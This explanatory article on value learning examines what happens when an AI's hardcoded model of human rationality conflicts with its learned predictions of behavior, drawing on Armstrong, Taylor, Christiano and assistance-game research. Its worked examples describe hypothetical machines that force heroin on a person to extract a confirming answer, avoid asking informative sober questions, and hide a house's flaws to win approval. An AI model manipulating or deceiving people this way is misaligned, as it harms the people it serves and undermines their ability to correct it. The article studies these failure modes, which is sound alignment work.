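# When an AI's Built-In Model of the Human Contradicts What It Has Learned About People

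## What two models of the human can an AI system hold?

Value learning is AI research that tries to infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, demonstrations and ratings, so that a machine can act on those wants without a programmer listing them all. Every method in the field assumes something about how wants turn into behavior. Designers often fix that assumption in advance, knowing it is at best roughly true. A machine given such an assumption may also have learned, from a great deal of data, how people actually behave.

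An assistant that orders groceries might learn from two years of receipts that one shopper buys cake on nine out of ten evenings when she comes home tired. Its designers have also given it a rule for inferring her tastes from her purchases, which is that shoppers buy what they value. Together, the rule and the receipts imply that she values cake highly, so the assistant begins to stock the freezer with it. But the prediction that she will buy cake is equally accurate whether she loves cake or would much rather have fruit in the house and buys cake because she is too tired to resist it.

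This assistant holds two models of the same person. Its world model, P, consists of its learned predictions of what will happen, including what people will do. Its human model, Q, is an assumption about how a person's wants lead to their actions, which the assistant uses to infer values from behavior. P improves as the receipts accumulate, but Q is hardcoded, meaning that the designer set it and the system's learning does not revise it.

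### From behavior to values

A reward function, R, gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation; the shopper's policy includes buying cake when tired. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for the map that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner (written g, to distinguish it from P) contains all of a person's rationality and all of her biases.

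Different pairs of planner and reward function can produce identical behavior. A shopper who loves cake and plans sensibly buys cake on tired evenings, but so does a shopper who prefers fruit and plans badly when tired, grabbing whatever is sweetest. Because their behavior is the same, which preference the assistant infers depends on Q, the designer's guess at g.

The inference itself is ordinary probability. The system starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over candidate reward functions before it has seen the person do anything. After it observes an action it moves to a posterior, the updated probabilities, by Bayes' rule:

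posterior(R given action) ∝ prior(R) × Q(action given R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The system computes the right-hand side for every candidate R, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A candidate becomes more probable when Q makes the observed action more likely under it than under the other candidates. P does not appear in the formula, so what the assistant has learned about tiredness and cake does not affect how it interprets a purchase unless someone builds that knowledge into Q.

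### Boltzmann rationality

Strict optimality makes a poor Q, since a single slip by the person would rule out her true reward function. The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value):

Q(a given R) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)), where the sum runs over every option b that the person could have chosen

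Here β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the assumed person picks the better option. When a choice has later consequences, the value of the whole course of action replaces the immediate reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of human behavior fit this template. For example, a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, and switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue.

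Suppose cake is worth 1 to the shopper and fruit 0. With β = 1, the probability that she picks cake is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or about 73%. With β = 5, it is 148.4 / (148.4 + 1), or a little over 99%. With β = 0, she chooses at random.

These figures determine how much the assistant infers from one trip to the shop. Suppose its prior puts 30% on "cake is worth 1 and fruit 0" and 70% on the reverse. After she buys one cake, the probability that she prefers cake rises to 54% if β = 1 and 98% if β = 5. Five cake purchases at β = 1 count as much as one at β = 5. For any β above zero, every cake purchase is evidence that she values cake, and β only affects how quickly that evidence outweighs the prior. The formula cannot represent a woman whose tiredness reliably leads her to choose the worse option.

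Researchers use noisy rationality partly because it often fits human behavior and partly because there are mathematical arguments for it. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that it explains human behavior better on various data sets, but add that people also err systematically and that repeated suboptimal actions throw the inference off. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for an agent that settles, on average, for a choice within some margin of the best. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and proves that it is the only model that satisfies a short list of axioms. Under the central axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, how strongly an agent favors one option over another should not depend on which other options are available.

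But Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of people, and notes that the central one fails when options resemble each other. In the grocery case, at β = 1, adding a second, indistinguishable cake to the shelf lowers the probability that the cake lover picks fruit from 27% to 16%, although her preferences have not changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, avoid this artifact in a block-building task by counting equivalent moves as a single move. The formula also leaves out learning. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, it represents an inability to optimize the true reward, so modeling a person who is still finding out what she likes requires a separate assumption about how her estimates improve.

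### Why a designer fixes Q at all

Because P predicts the shopper so well, a system can do without Q for some purposes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering economics and machine learning, note that a system can learn someone's decision rule from enough pairs of situations and actions without assuming that the actions are any good. The rationality assumption comes in when the aim is to recover preferences. One of their examples is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Economists had to infer what car buyers wanted, and could then estimate how buyers would respond to a different tax and whether they would be better off.

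The grocery assistant is in a similar position. With P alone, it can imitate the shopper, which means buying cake on evenings when she is tired. To choose better than she does on those evenings, it needs R.

Better predictions of a person's behavior do not reveal her reward function, R. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that already knows a person's entire policy. It still cannot compute how likely her behavior is under a given reward function, because that likelihood is a sum over all possible planners, weighted by their probabilities, and is undefined until someone supplies those probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this gap to Hume's point that statements about what is do not imply statements about what ought to be, and they prove that a preference for simple explanations does not close it. Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes the difficulty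 in more practical terms, as a designer having no guidance on how to separate the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part.

So the designer must add something, and one option is to hardcode a specific model of human biases. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in a note introducing Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that such a model will probably be incomplete and inaccurate, but should work better than assuming humans are optimal, and that designers can improve it as they notice failures. This argument depends heavily on designers noticing the failures, since they can't correct the ones they miss.

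The assumption sits in a different place in each of the main approaches:

- Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, and its Q is the assumption that the behavior is optimal or nearly so, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call "demonstration-by-expert".
- In an assistance game, the cooperative game that the same paper introduced, only the human knows the reward function and the machine must infer it and act on it, so Q is the policy that the machine expects the human to follow.
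- Reward modeling trains a model to predict human ratings or comparisons and then trains an AI system to score well on it; Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the Boltzmann formula for comparisons of short video clips, plus a hand-set 10% chance that the rater answers at random.
- Debate has two AI systems argue while a judge picks the winner, and its Q is a claim about the judge, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

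The form of Q can matter more than the value of β. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's task, a person and a robot build one of two shapes together. In one of their cases, a robot that expects the person to act as though she were alone, and that starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, will finish that shape whatever she does next. Raising β, so that the robot assumes a more rational human, does not help. A robot that expects her to choose moves partly to inform it can recover from the same starting point.

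Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that designers of reward models typically use one constant value of β, the rationality parameter, for all raters. This amounts to treating bias as uniform noise. Debate has no formula to adjust, but it needs true arguments to have a systematic advantage with the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, regard human bias as an important reason to doubt that they will. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise starts by observing that people judge partly by prior belief and intuition.

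### Misspecification and inconsistency

Q is misspecified when it differs from how people really behave, whether or not the system detects the difference. P and Q are inconsistent when they give different probabilities to the same human action.

The letters P and Q come from a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, under Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Jessica Taylor, another researcher, was trying to work out what kind of system Armstrong was criticizing, and gave a test for inconsistency. The test averages Q's prediction over all the reward functions the system considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the result with P. For the grocery assistant at β = 1, with its 30/70 prior, the average is 41% for cake, while P gives 90%.

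Part of that gap comes from uncertainty about her tastes, and it will shrink as she buys more cakes. Each purchase shifts the posterior toward the cake lover and raises Q's prediction, but at β = 1 that prediction can never pass 73%. The remaining distance to 90% is a real conflict between Q and P, and if P is accurate, Q is false.

If β is instead 2.2, a cake lover buys cake 90% of the time, so P and Q agree exactly once the assistant is convinced that the shopper loves cake. If the shopper actually prefers fruit, Q is as false as before, but the system has no sign of it. Armstrong made much the same point in reply to Taylor. Q might model the human as perfectly rational, while P correctly predicts that a person who has been forced to take heroin will go on to take more. A strange enough reward function can still reconcile the two, one in which the person likes heroin only if someone forces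 it on her. Agreement between P and Q is therefore weak evidence that Q is right.

Three situations follow, and they call for different remedies.

**Q is false and the system cannot detect the error.** In an essay on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. If Q assumes that people know everything about the world, the system concludes that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. If the system has no separate source of predictions about what people know, it has nothing to check that assumption against.

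**P and Q are one joint model.** The system uses the same hypotheses about people's wants and biases to predict their behavior and to interpret it. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. A model that treated her as optimal apart from random noise assigned a very high probability, after six days of waiting, to her not caring about the task. A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present extra weight, and inferred the reward, the noise and the discounting together. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring. P and Q cannot disagree in a joint model, but the model is still misspecified if it omits Alice's actual bias.

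**Q is false and P shows it.** The grocery assistant at β = 1 is an example. The system has the knowledge to correct its picture of the shopper, but in a component that its value inference never uses. Taylor objected that, as far as she knew, nobody had advocated such a design as a good way to learn human values. Paul Christiano, another participant, found separate models "already quite weird" and said that the usual design would be a single model with values as hidden structure inside it, though he doubted that anyone could build a good one. Armstrong answered that P is "useless for figuring out what human values are", however well it predicts, so something has to serve as Q. A designer can also end up with two models unintentionally, by adding a Boltzmann rule to a system that has already learned from other data how people behave.

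## What does the agent do when the two models disagree?

An assistant uses a model of the person at two points. Before it acts, it predicts how she will respond to each possible action. After she responds, it infers from her response what she wants. It always makes this inference with Q, the hardcoded human model. Some designs also use Q for the predictions, while others use the more accurate world model P, and a false Q causes different mistakes in each kind of design.

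Armstrong, Taylor and Christiano mainly discussed this difference in a 2016 forum exchange. Armstrong had claimed that a machine in an assistance game, if it could predict and manipulate people, would force them to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy. Taylor disagreed. As she understood assistance games, the machine treats the person's reward function as a historical fact, so nothing it does now can change it. They debated this using the example of a machine deciding whether to give someone heroin.

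### Planning with Q alone

In Taylor's version, the machine starts with a 40% probability that the person likes heroin. A dose is worth +5 to her if she does and −5 if she does not, and going without is worth 0 either way. After the machine has acted, she says whether she likes heroin. Under Q, her answer is correct 80% of the time, whether or not she has had the drug.

value of a dose = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

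Since −1 is worse than 0, the machine gives her nothing.

Averaging over what she might say gives the same answer. Under Q, the probability that she says yes after a dose is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. A yes would raise the probability that she likes heroin to 0.32 / 0.44, about 73%, and the estimated value of the dose to about +2.3. A no would lower the probability to 14% and the estimated value to about −3.6. The average of these two values, weighted by 44% and 56%, is again −1. So the machine gains nothing by drugging her in the hope of a yes, because it expects the possible noes to offset the possible yeses.

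Q is wrong about her, since in the example anyone who has just had heroin says yes. Here the error happens to protect her, because the machine does not predict that heroin would change her answer and so has no reason to give her heroin to get that answer.

The protection lasts only until the person takes heroin for some other reason. Taylor accepted that a machine that had already manipulated someone into liking heroin would then confirm that the person wanted it. With the numbers in this example, one yes after an accidental dose raises the probability that the person likes heroin to 73%, so the machine values the next dose at +2.3 and supplies it. If it treats each answer as separate evidence, three yeses raise the probability to about 98%. Taylor asked Armstrong whether his real concern was that such a Q would predict badly and that the machine would eventually replace it. A machine with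 a hardcoded Q cannot replace it and can only become more certain about the person's tastes.

### Predicting with P and interpreting with Q

To make sense of Armstrong's claim, Taylor wrote down the kind of machine that would behave as he described. The machine takes an action a, the person responds with h, and an outcome w follows. (Taylor writes U, for utility function, where the formulas below have R.) The machine updates its beliefs about what she values by Bayes' rule, just as the grocery assistant does, and arrives at a posterior, Q(R given h, a). It then values each outcome by averaging over the reward functions that remain plausible after her response:

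V(w, h, a) = Σ Q(R given h, a) × R(w), where the sum runs over every R

Finally, it scores each of its own possible actions, using P for how she will respond and for what will happen:

score(a) = Σ P(h given a) × P(w given a, h) × V(w, h, a), where the sum runs over every response h and outcome w

Call this the mixed rule. Q decides what a yes would mean, and P decides how likely the machine is to hear one.

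Suppose P is certain that a person who has just had heroin will say that she likes it. The machine no longer gives any weight to the possibility of a no, so only the favorable interpretation enters the score:

score(dose) = 1 × (0.727 × 5 + 0.273 × (−5)) ≈ +2.3

Going without the drug still scores 0 whatever she says, so the machine gives it to her. Its prior, the payoffs and Q are the same as when it refrained, and the only change is that it now predicts her answer accurately. The prediction doesn't have to be certain. With these numbers, the dose scores above zero whenever the probability of a yes under P is above 61%. Under Q, that probability is 44%.

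If she will say yes after a dose whether or not she likes heroin, her yes is no evidence that she likes it, and the probability that she does should stay at 40%. The machine predicts that yes with certainty but still plans to raise the probability to 73% when it hears it. This breaks the rule Christiano calls conservation of expected evidence, that a reasoner cannot expect evidence to move its beliefs in a known direction.

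The mixed rule also gives the machine a reason not to ask. Suppose it could ask her first without a penalty, and P predicts that she will say no while sober. A machine that plans with Q alone would ask. It expects a yes 44% of the time and would give the dose only then, so its expected score from asking is 0.44 × 2.27, or about 1, which beats doing nothing. A machine that follows the mixed rule predicts the no, which would cut the probability that she likes heroin to 14%. Even if it then drugged her and she said yes, the probability would rise only to 40%, where a dose scores −1. Asking first therefore leads to a score of 0, while drugging her without asking leads to +2.3.

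Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises a more general doubt about machines that are supposed to defer to people because they are unsure what people want. Neth criticizes the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which that uncertainty always leads the machine to defer. Neth objects that a machine might not value learning, and that even one that does might fail to learn people's actual preferences. The heroin machine has both problems. It avoids the sober answer, which it could get without losing anything, and acts on a drugged answer that reveals nothing.

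One partial remedy, which Armstrong suggests in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, is to infer a person's values from data that the machine cannot influence, perhaps her behavior over the previous year. The machine would then be estimating her past reward function. In the heroin example, the probability would be fixed at 40% before the machine chose anything, and a dose would score −1 even with a perfect P. But Armstrong also wanted to use what people would have endorsed during that year if asked, and he points out that this makes manipulation possible again, because the machine can influence the answers through its choice of questions.

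### Christiano's objection

Christiano doubted that anyone would build such a machine. He asked Armstrong to imagine a designer who wrongly assumes that people are perfectly reliable when they say they like death, and a machine that can easily make someone say so. Christiano did not think the machine would do it, even if death were easier to bring about than what the person really wanted. "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior", he wrote. If the machine takes the statement as evidence, he argued, it must be failing to recognize its own influence on what the person says, and so it has no reason to use that influence.

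He could see only two ways to get the behavior. A designer might directly specify how the machine should update on its observations, instead of modeling how those observations arise. Or the designer might make the person's preferences depend causally on what the machine does. He didn't think researchers would do either.

In Armstrong's delivery robot example, the designer does make the preferences depend on the machine. The robot does not know whether a customer wants a package at home or at the office, and it is penalized for the extra energy that a trip to the office uses. Suppose the designer defines the right destination as home if the customer would say "home" when asked. The robot then has an incentive to make her say "home", because her answer determines which destination is right. Christiano replied that it would be far more natural to treat her answer as a product of preferences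 she already has. A robot built that way would have an incentive to learn what she prefers but would gain nothing by influencing her answer.

Taylor's mixed rule is closer to the other route. Its formula for updating on a response is a fixed rule for interpreting human behavior, and the machine's knowledge of how its own actions produce that behavior is kept separately, in P. The dilemma Christiano describes assumes that a machine either recognizes its influence or does not. Under the mixed rule, the machine takes its influence into account when choosing an action but ignores it when interpreting the result.

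So Christiano is right that an ordinary Bayesian agent, with a single set of probabilities for predicting and updating, would never give a dose of heroin just to get a yes. Whether that settles the matter depends on how people build systems. He asked why anyone who trusted Q enough to interpret behavior with it would not also plan with it, and he argued that a bad Q would make the machine perform badly whatever else it had. In the heroin calculation, adding an accurate P to a bad Q turned a correct decision into a harmful one, which supports his argument. But a team that ends up with two models by accident has built something like the mixed rule, even if nobody on the team would defend that rule.

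By the end, the disagreement was narrower than it had first seemed. Armstrong conceded that machines would not manipulate in this way if values came causally before the machine's actions, but he said that this was hard to arrange and that most proposals for value learning violated the condition. He also said that he had not seen a decent Bayesian approach. Christiano agreed "in some sense", since specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult. But he thought this was a direct criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a good enough model, and that Armstrong should have presented it as one. Another commenter, who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, suggested that its algorithms were meant to learn short-term, instrumental preferences, not human values in full. That makes a false Q less serious, although the heroin decision requires only one short-term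 preference.

### A reward function that absorbs the behavior

Armstrong did not accept Taylor's reconstruction. The machine he had in mind did not need a Q that disagreed with P, because it could settle on the strange reward function under which she likes being forced to take heroin. In a similar example he gave, someone threatens a person with a gun and orders her to report that she is maximally happy. A sensible model implies that she is lying, but a model in which she is rational implies that she enjoys being threatened.

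He wrote *Heroin model* because his conversation with Taylor had shown him that people weren't understanding his point. In the post's example, a machine can either force heroin on a person or not. The person then does one of five things, ranging from strongly seeking heroin out to strongly avoiding it. Her actions have almost no value in themselves and matter only as evidence of what she prefers. She will seek heroin desperately if the machine forces it on her and moderately avoid it otherwise. The machine treats her preferences as an unchangeable fact about the past, as Taylor said it should.

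At first the machine does not know how she would react. It puts 45% on her being strongly averse to heroin, 45% on her being mildly averse and 10% on her strongly wanting it. Leaving her alone is worth 2, 1 and −2 in those cases, which comes to 1.15, and the machine correctly refrains. (Armstrong gives this as a lower bound, because other hypotheses have a little weight as well.)

Then the machine learns how people behave. Only one reward function fits a rational person who craves heroin after a forced dose and avoids it otherwise. That function assigns 2 to forcing the drug on her and 1 to leaving her alone, so the machine forces it on her. Learning more about people has made its decision worse, and P and Q never disagree. Armstrong blames the assumed link between reward and behavior, because the person in the example is not acting rationally.

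Inferring a value of 2 from her craving is questionable. Craving shows that once she has had the drug, she would rather have more than go without, but not that she is better off than if nobody had given it to her. A reward function that assigns an addict 0 for a second dose and −2 for going without predicts the same craving, yet under it forcing the drug on her scores at most 0 and leaving her alone still scores 1. Her behavior within each situation therefore does not reveal how she would rank the two situations.

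Armstrong makes this point himself in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, which states the problem in the formal language of assistance games. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for an assistance game.) The game begins in a fixed state where no reward is at stake. The robot has one manipulative action available, which might be a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If it takes that action, the human spends the rest of the game pursuing one reward function, and if it does not, she pursues another. Her policy as a whole is a compound:

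human policy = I × (best policy for the manipulated reward) + (1 − I) × (best policy for the original reward)

Here, I equals 1 if the robot manipulated her and 0 if not. Armstrong considers what a robot could infer from such a policy if it knows the pattern but not the two reward functions.

The robot could conclude that the human is partly irrational and that manipulation pulls her away from a single true reward. That conclusion would be right, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that her policy alone does not support it over the alternatives, so someone would have to give the robot extra information. Armstrong notes that a robot able to recognize all of its own manipulative actions would never have had a problem.

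The agent could instead conclude that its first action determines the human's reward function. It would then manipulate her whenever it expected the manipulated reward to be easier to maximize, as he had predicted in the forum discussion.

A robot might also decide that the human has always had one compound reward function, which values one thing if she is manipulated and another if she isn't. This robot is only learning about a fixed fact, so it is formally unbiased. Armstrong objects that its conclusion is false, because the human knows her original reward function, not the compound one. He adds that the robot still chooses in practice which part of the compound applies, and will favor the part it expects to score higher on.

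Which part scores higher depends on the scale of each. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best policy unchanged, so her behavior is compatible with any scaling of the two parts. The designer's prior has to supply the scale. Armstrong suggests that a designer might therefore scale both parts so that neither looks more attractive and the robot has no reason to manipulate her. But the robot would first have to recognize the reward as a compound, which depends partly on how the reward is described. If "A if manipulated, B if not" and its mirror image, "B if manipulated, A if not", are treated as the basic rewards, then plain A becomes a compound of the two: the first if manipulated, the second if not. A preference for simple explanations may not help either. Armstrong suggests that a person dosed with heroin might look to the robot like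 something that approximately maximizes the stimulation of opioid receptors, which is much simpler than a real human.

A commenter on that post argued that the assistance game may be too limited to represent manipulation. Both players can see the state of the world, and only the human's reward function is hidden, so the game has no variable for a change in her mind. Representing such a change would require another hidden state and a rule for how the robot's actions affect it. The criticism is fair, and it means that a robot built on the unmodified game cannot represent how its actions have changed her mind.

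### Three cases from assistance games

In the published theory, a machine in an assistance game plans with Q alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see everything relevant. The robot then follows its policy on the assumption that the human follows hers. This assumes more than that she acts optimally by herself, because her policy may include teaching the robot or signaling to it. The robot keeps the assumption even if P shows it to be false.

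In 2016, participants in a colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, looked for cases where this goes wrong even though the robot has a correct model of the world and its prior includes the best reward function. They were enthusiastic about assistance games and noted that a robot still updates toward the right reward function if the human is noisy or slightly biased, but they came up with three cases where it does not.

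**Circular preferences.** A person offered two options at a time picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. No set of values can reproduce her choices between pairs, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. The robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is worth 5. In the second, A is worth 0, B is worth 5 and C is worth 10. The penalty for showing all three options is 1.

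If she always chose the best option available, showing her B and C would yield 10 on either hypothesis, showing all three would yield 9, and showing A with either of the others would yield 7.5 on average. The robot therefore shows her B and C. She picks B, and the robot concludes that B is her favorite. Had it shown her all three, she would have picked C more often than B, which is evidence for the other hypothesis. The mixed rule leads to the same menu because, with accurate predictions of her choices, B and C still score 10, compared with 7.5 for A and C, about 7.3 for all three and 0 for A and B. In both designs, the menu the robot chooses determines what it learns about her, and it never sees the choices that would have shown its beliefs about her to be wrong.

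Suppose a person wants to solve a hard mathematical puzzle but cannot do it without a hint from the robot. The robot may know this, but in the assistance game it must assume that she plays optimally, and an optimal player who wanted to solve the puzzle would solve it. So when she gives up, the robot infers that she did not want to solve it. If giving a hint carries any penalty, however small, the robot never gives one.

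This depends on planning with Q, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the solution is worth 10 to her if she cares about the puzzle and 0 if she doesn't, the robot considers both equally likely, and giving a hint subtracts 1 from the score. If the robot plans with Q, it expects her to need no help, so withholding the hint scores 5 on average and giving it scores 4. Under the mixed rule, the robot knows that she will give up without a hint and that it will interpret this as indifference, so withholding the hint scores 0. With a hint, there is an even chance that she solves the puzzle, which the robot will interpret as proof that she cares. Giving the hint therefore scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, so the robot gives it.

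So the design that drugs people is more helpful here. But the robot gives the hint because it expects to see evidence that she is satisfied, and that evidence can mislead it too. If P predicted that she would politely finish any puzzle once she had a hint, the robot would score the hint at 9 however little she cared.

**The house with hidden flaws.** A robot builds a house, and a person then approves it or has it torn down. The robot builds a flawless house 80% of the time. It can leave any flaws visible or hide them, which always works. Any house she rejects is worth 0, and an ordinary house she approves is worth 10. The robot does not know how she feels about deception. A deceptive house she approves is worth −100 under one hypothesis and 11 under the other.

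The colloquium concluded that the cooperative solution is to build the deceptive house and rely on the person to reject it if it is flawed. She cannot see the flaws, so she does not reject it. Because the robot believes she would have rejected the house if she minded deception, it infers over time that she must think manipulation is wonderful.

The payoffs as stated do not quite support this. Suppose the robot plans with Q and assigns even odds to her liking or hating deception. A deceptive house is worth 11 if she likes deception and approves it, and 0 if she hates deception and rejects it, so its average value is 5.5. An honest house is worth 8, because she approves it in the 80% of cases where it has no flaws. So a robot building one house would build it honestly, unless it already thought the probability that she likes deception was above 8/11, or about 73%.

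The conclusion needs a further assumption, most likely that the −100 applies only to flawed houses and that, under Q, she can spot flaws the robot has hidden. The remark that she should reject the house "if it is flawed" suggests this. A person who hates deception would then approve a deceptive house when it was sound, so if a sound house is worth the usual 10, the average would be 8. A person who likes deception would still get 11. At even odds the average is 9.5, which is more than 8. Alternatively, the robot might expect to build many houses. One deceptive house is worth 2.5 less in expectation but, by the robot's own assumptions, reveals which hypothesis is true. The robot can then build whichever kind she prefers, for an average of 9.5 per house. If her verdict on a deceptive house is the only way it can find out, the experiment raises the expected total once the robot builds at least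 three houses.

The mixed rule needs no such repair. P predicts that she will approve the deceptive house, and under Q only someone who likes deception would approve it. So the robot scores the deceptive house at 11 and the honest one at 8, and it deceives her from the start, even if it began with only a small probability that she likes deception.

### One joint model

A joint model removes the split between predicting and interpreting. According to another participant in the forum discussion, Hadfield-Menell was already considering this approach in 2016, with hypotheses that each covered both a person's reward function and their psychology.

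Suppose the joint model correctly describes how each person behaves. A person who has just had heroin says yes whatever her tastes, the circular chooser makes the same choices whichever option is best for her, nobody solves the puzzle without a hint, and nobody rejects a house whose flaws she cannot see. These responses then have the same probability under both hypotheses, so they do not change the odds. The table compares the result with those of the two other designs, listing the chosen action's score first and the main alternative's second.

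| Example | Predicts and interprets with Q | Predicts with P, interprets with Q | One joint model with the right biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | Refrains (0 against −1) | Gives the dose (2.3 against 0) | Refrains (0 against −1) |
| Circular preferences | Shows B and C, infers that B is best (10 against 9) | Shows B and C, infers that B is best (10 against 7.5) | Shows B and C or A and C (7.5 each), stays undecided |
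| Puzzle | Withholds the hint (5 against 4) | Gives the hint (4 against 0) | Gives the hint (4 against 0) |
| House, as stated | Builds honestly if there is one house (8 against 5.5) | Hides the flaws (11 against 8) | Builds honestly (8 against −44.5) |

The machine with the joint model makes the sensible choice in every row, and in the circular case it stays uncertain, as the colloquium wanted. But the examples guarantee this by giving the machine the correct account of each person's irrationality. The machine in Armstrong's *Heroin model* also has a single consistent set of probabilities, yet it forces the drug on people because its only account of them is that they are rational.

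The joint model's decision also depends heavily on its prior. It doesn't give heroin because it started with a 40% probability that the person likes it, and hearing "yes" from people who have had the drug will never change that probability. If it had started at 60%, a dose would have been worth +1 and it would have given the drug, with no better evidence about her. Sober answers would help if the model is right to treat them as informative. But as Armstrong observes in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an addict may prefer to continue even though she would have chosen never to start, and the design of an assistance game doesn't determine which of those preferences the machine should count as hers.

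## Does more data or human correction repair a false assumption?

A designer who cannot list a person's biases correctly might still hope that a false Q does only temporary harm. The machine keeps observing people, so the evidence might eventually outweigh Q. People can also object to the machine's mistakes or try to switch it off.

### Convergence to the wrong answer

With enough data, a Bayesian learner usually arrives at the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses. When Q is false, the truth is missing, because every hypothesis about R comes with the same false account of how R leads to behavior. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses that fit the data most closely. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a person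 choosing among options is

D(R) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a given R)), where the sum runs over every option a

Here P(a) is how often the person actually chooses a. The divergence is zero when Q equals P. Each observed choice shifts the log odds between two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their divergences, so learning is faster when that difference is larger.

Suppose a woman values salad over cake but takes cake at 70% of her lunches, because the canteen puts it next to the till. The machine uses Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, and its Q has no term for placement. Under Q, her choices depend only on the gap between what cake and salad are worth to her, so the machine looks for the gap that yields 70%:

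inferred gap = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 in favor of cake

standard error ≈ 1 / √(n × 0.7 × 0.3), where n is the number of lunches

More data makes the machine's estimate of the gap more precise, but the estimate still has the wrong sign. Its standard error falls from 0.22 after 100 lunches to 0.02 after 10,000.

A good prior delays this only briefly. Suppose the machine starts with odds of a million to one that salad is worth 0.5 more than cake, rather than cake being worth 0.85 more than salad. The salad hypothesis predicts cake at 38% of lunches and has a divergence of 0.21, while the cake hypothesis has a divergence of zero. Each lunch multiplies the odds on cake by about 1.24 on average, so the two hypotheses are about equally likely after about 65 lunches.

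P and Q now agree, as they did for the grocery assistant at β = 2.2, so the machine's predictions don't reveal the mistake. The error is now entirely in R, which nobody observes.

Varying the situation helps more than repeating it. Suppose the canteen sometimes puts the salad next to the till, and on those days she takes cake only 20% of the time. If it does this every other day, she takes cake at 45% of lunches overall, and the machine infers a gap of 0.20 in favor of salad. If it does this one day in five, the overall figure is 60%, and the machine infers a gap of 0.41 in favor of cake. The machine finds the best fit on average across the situations it sees, so its estimate of her values depends on the canteen's schedule. The variation does make the conflict detectable, because Q predicts the same figure every day and P does not.

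The machine may also never settle. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives an example in which the posterior does not converge to any limiting distribution. This can happen in the canteen too. Suppose the machine considers only two hypotheses, that cake is worth 1 more than salad or the reverse, and she actually takes each half the time. The two hypotheses fit equally badly. Each cake adds 1 to the log odds and each salad subtracts 1, so the log odds wander at random. After 10,000 lunches the two counts will typically differ by something like 100, which makes the machine overwhelmingly certain of one hypothesis. Chance determines which one, and enough further lunches will reverse it.

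### What a machine can get wrong about a person

Placement is one of many things that a system's model of a person can leave out. Steinhardt and Evans write that a system may misunderstand someone's actions, the information she has or her long-term plans.

A simple error about actions is to assume that a person could have done something she could not. The system may then infer that she strongly values not doing it. Recognizing an action also requires assumptions. In one example, someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. If a system uses an off-the-shelf program to label actions in video, whether it treats the blow as a choice that reveals the pilot's values depends on how that program distinguishes actions from reflexes. Inverse reinforcement learning cannot learn this distinction because it never observes the mental processes that lead from values to movements.

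The cafe example involved an error about information. A person who takes a drug widely known not to work might falsely believe it works, might have picked up the wrong pill, or might want the side effects. Each explanation implies different preferences. Forgetting is even harder to represent. A system that watches someone repeatedly reset her passwords might infer that she likes resetting them.

A test of predictive accuracy is most likely to miss errors about a person's plans. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. The hypothesis that she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A hypothesis that includes her real goal could predict all 100, but if a small error elsewhere makes it wrong on two days, it scores lower than the false one. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that finer detail, such as how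 she goes about the task, would favor the true hypothesis. But they point to language modeling, where simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

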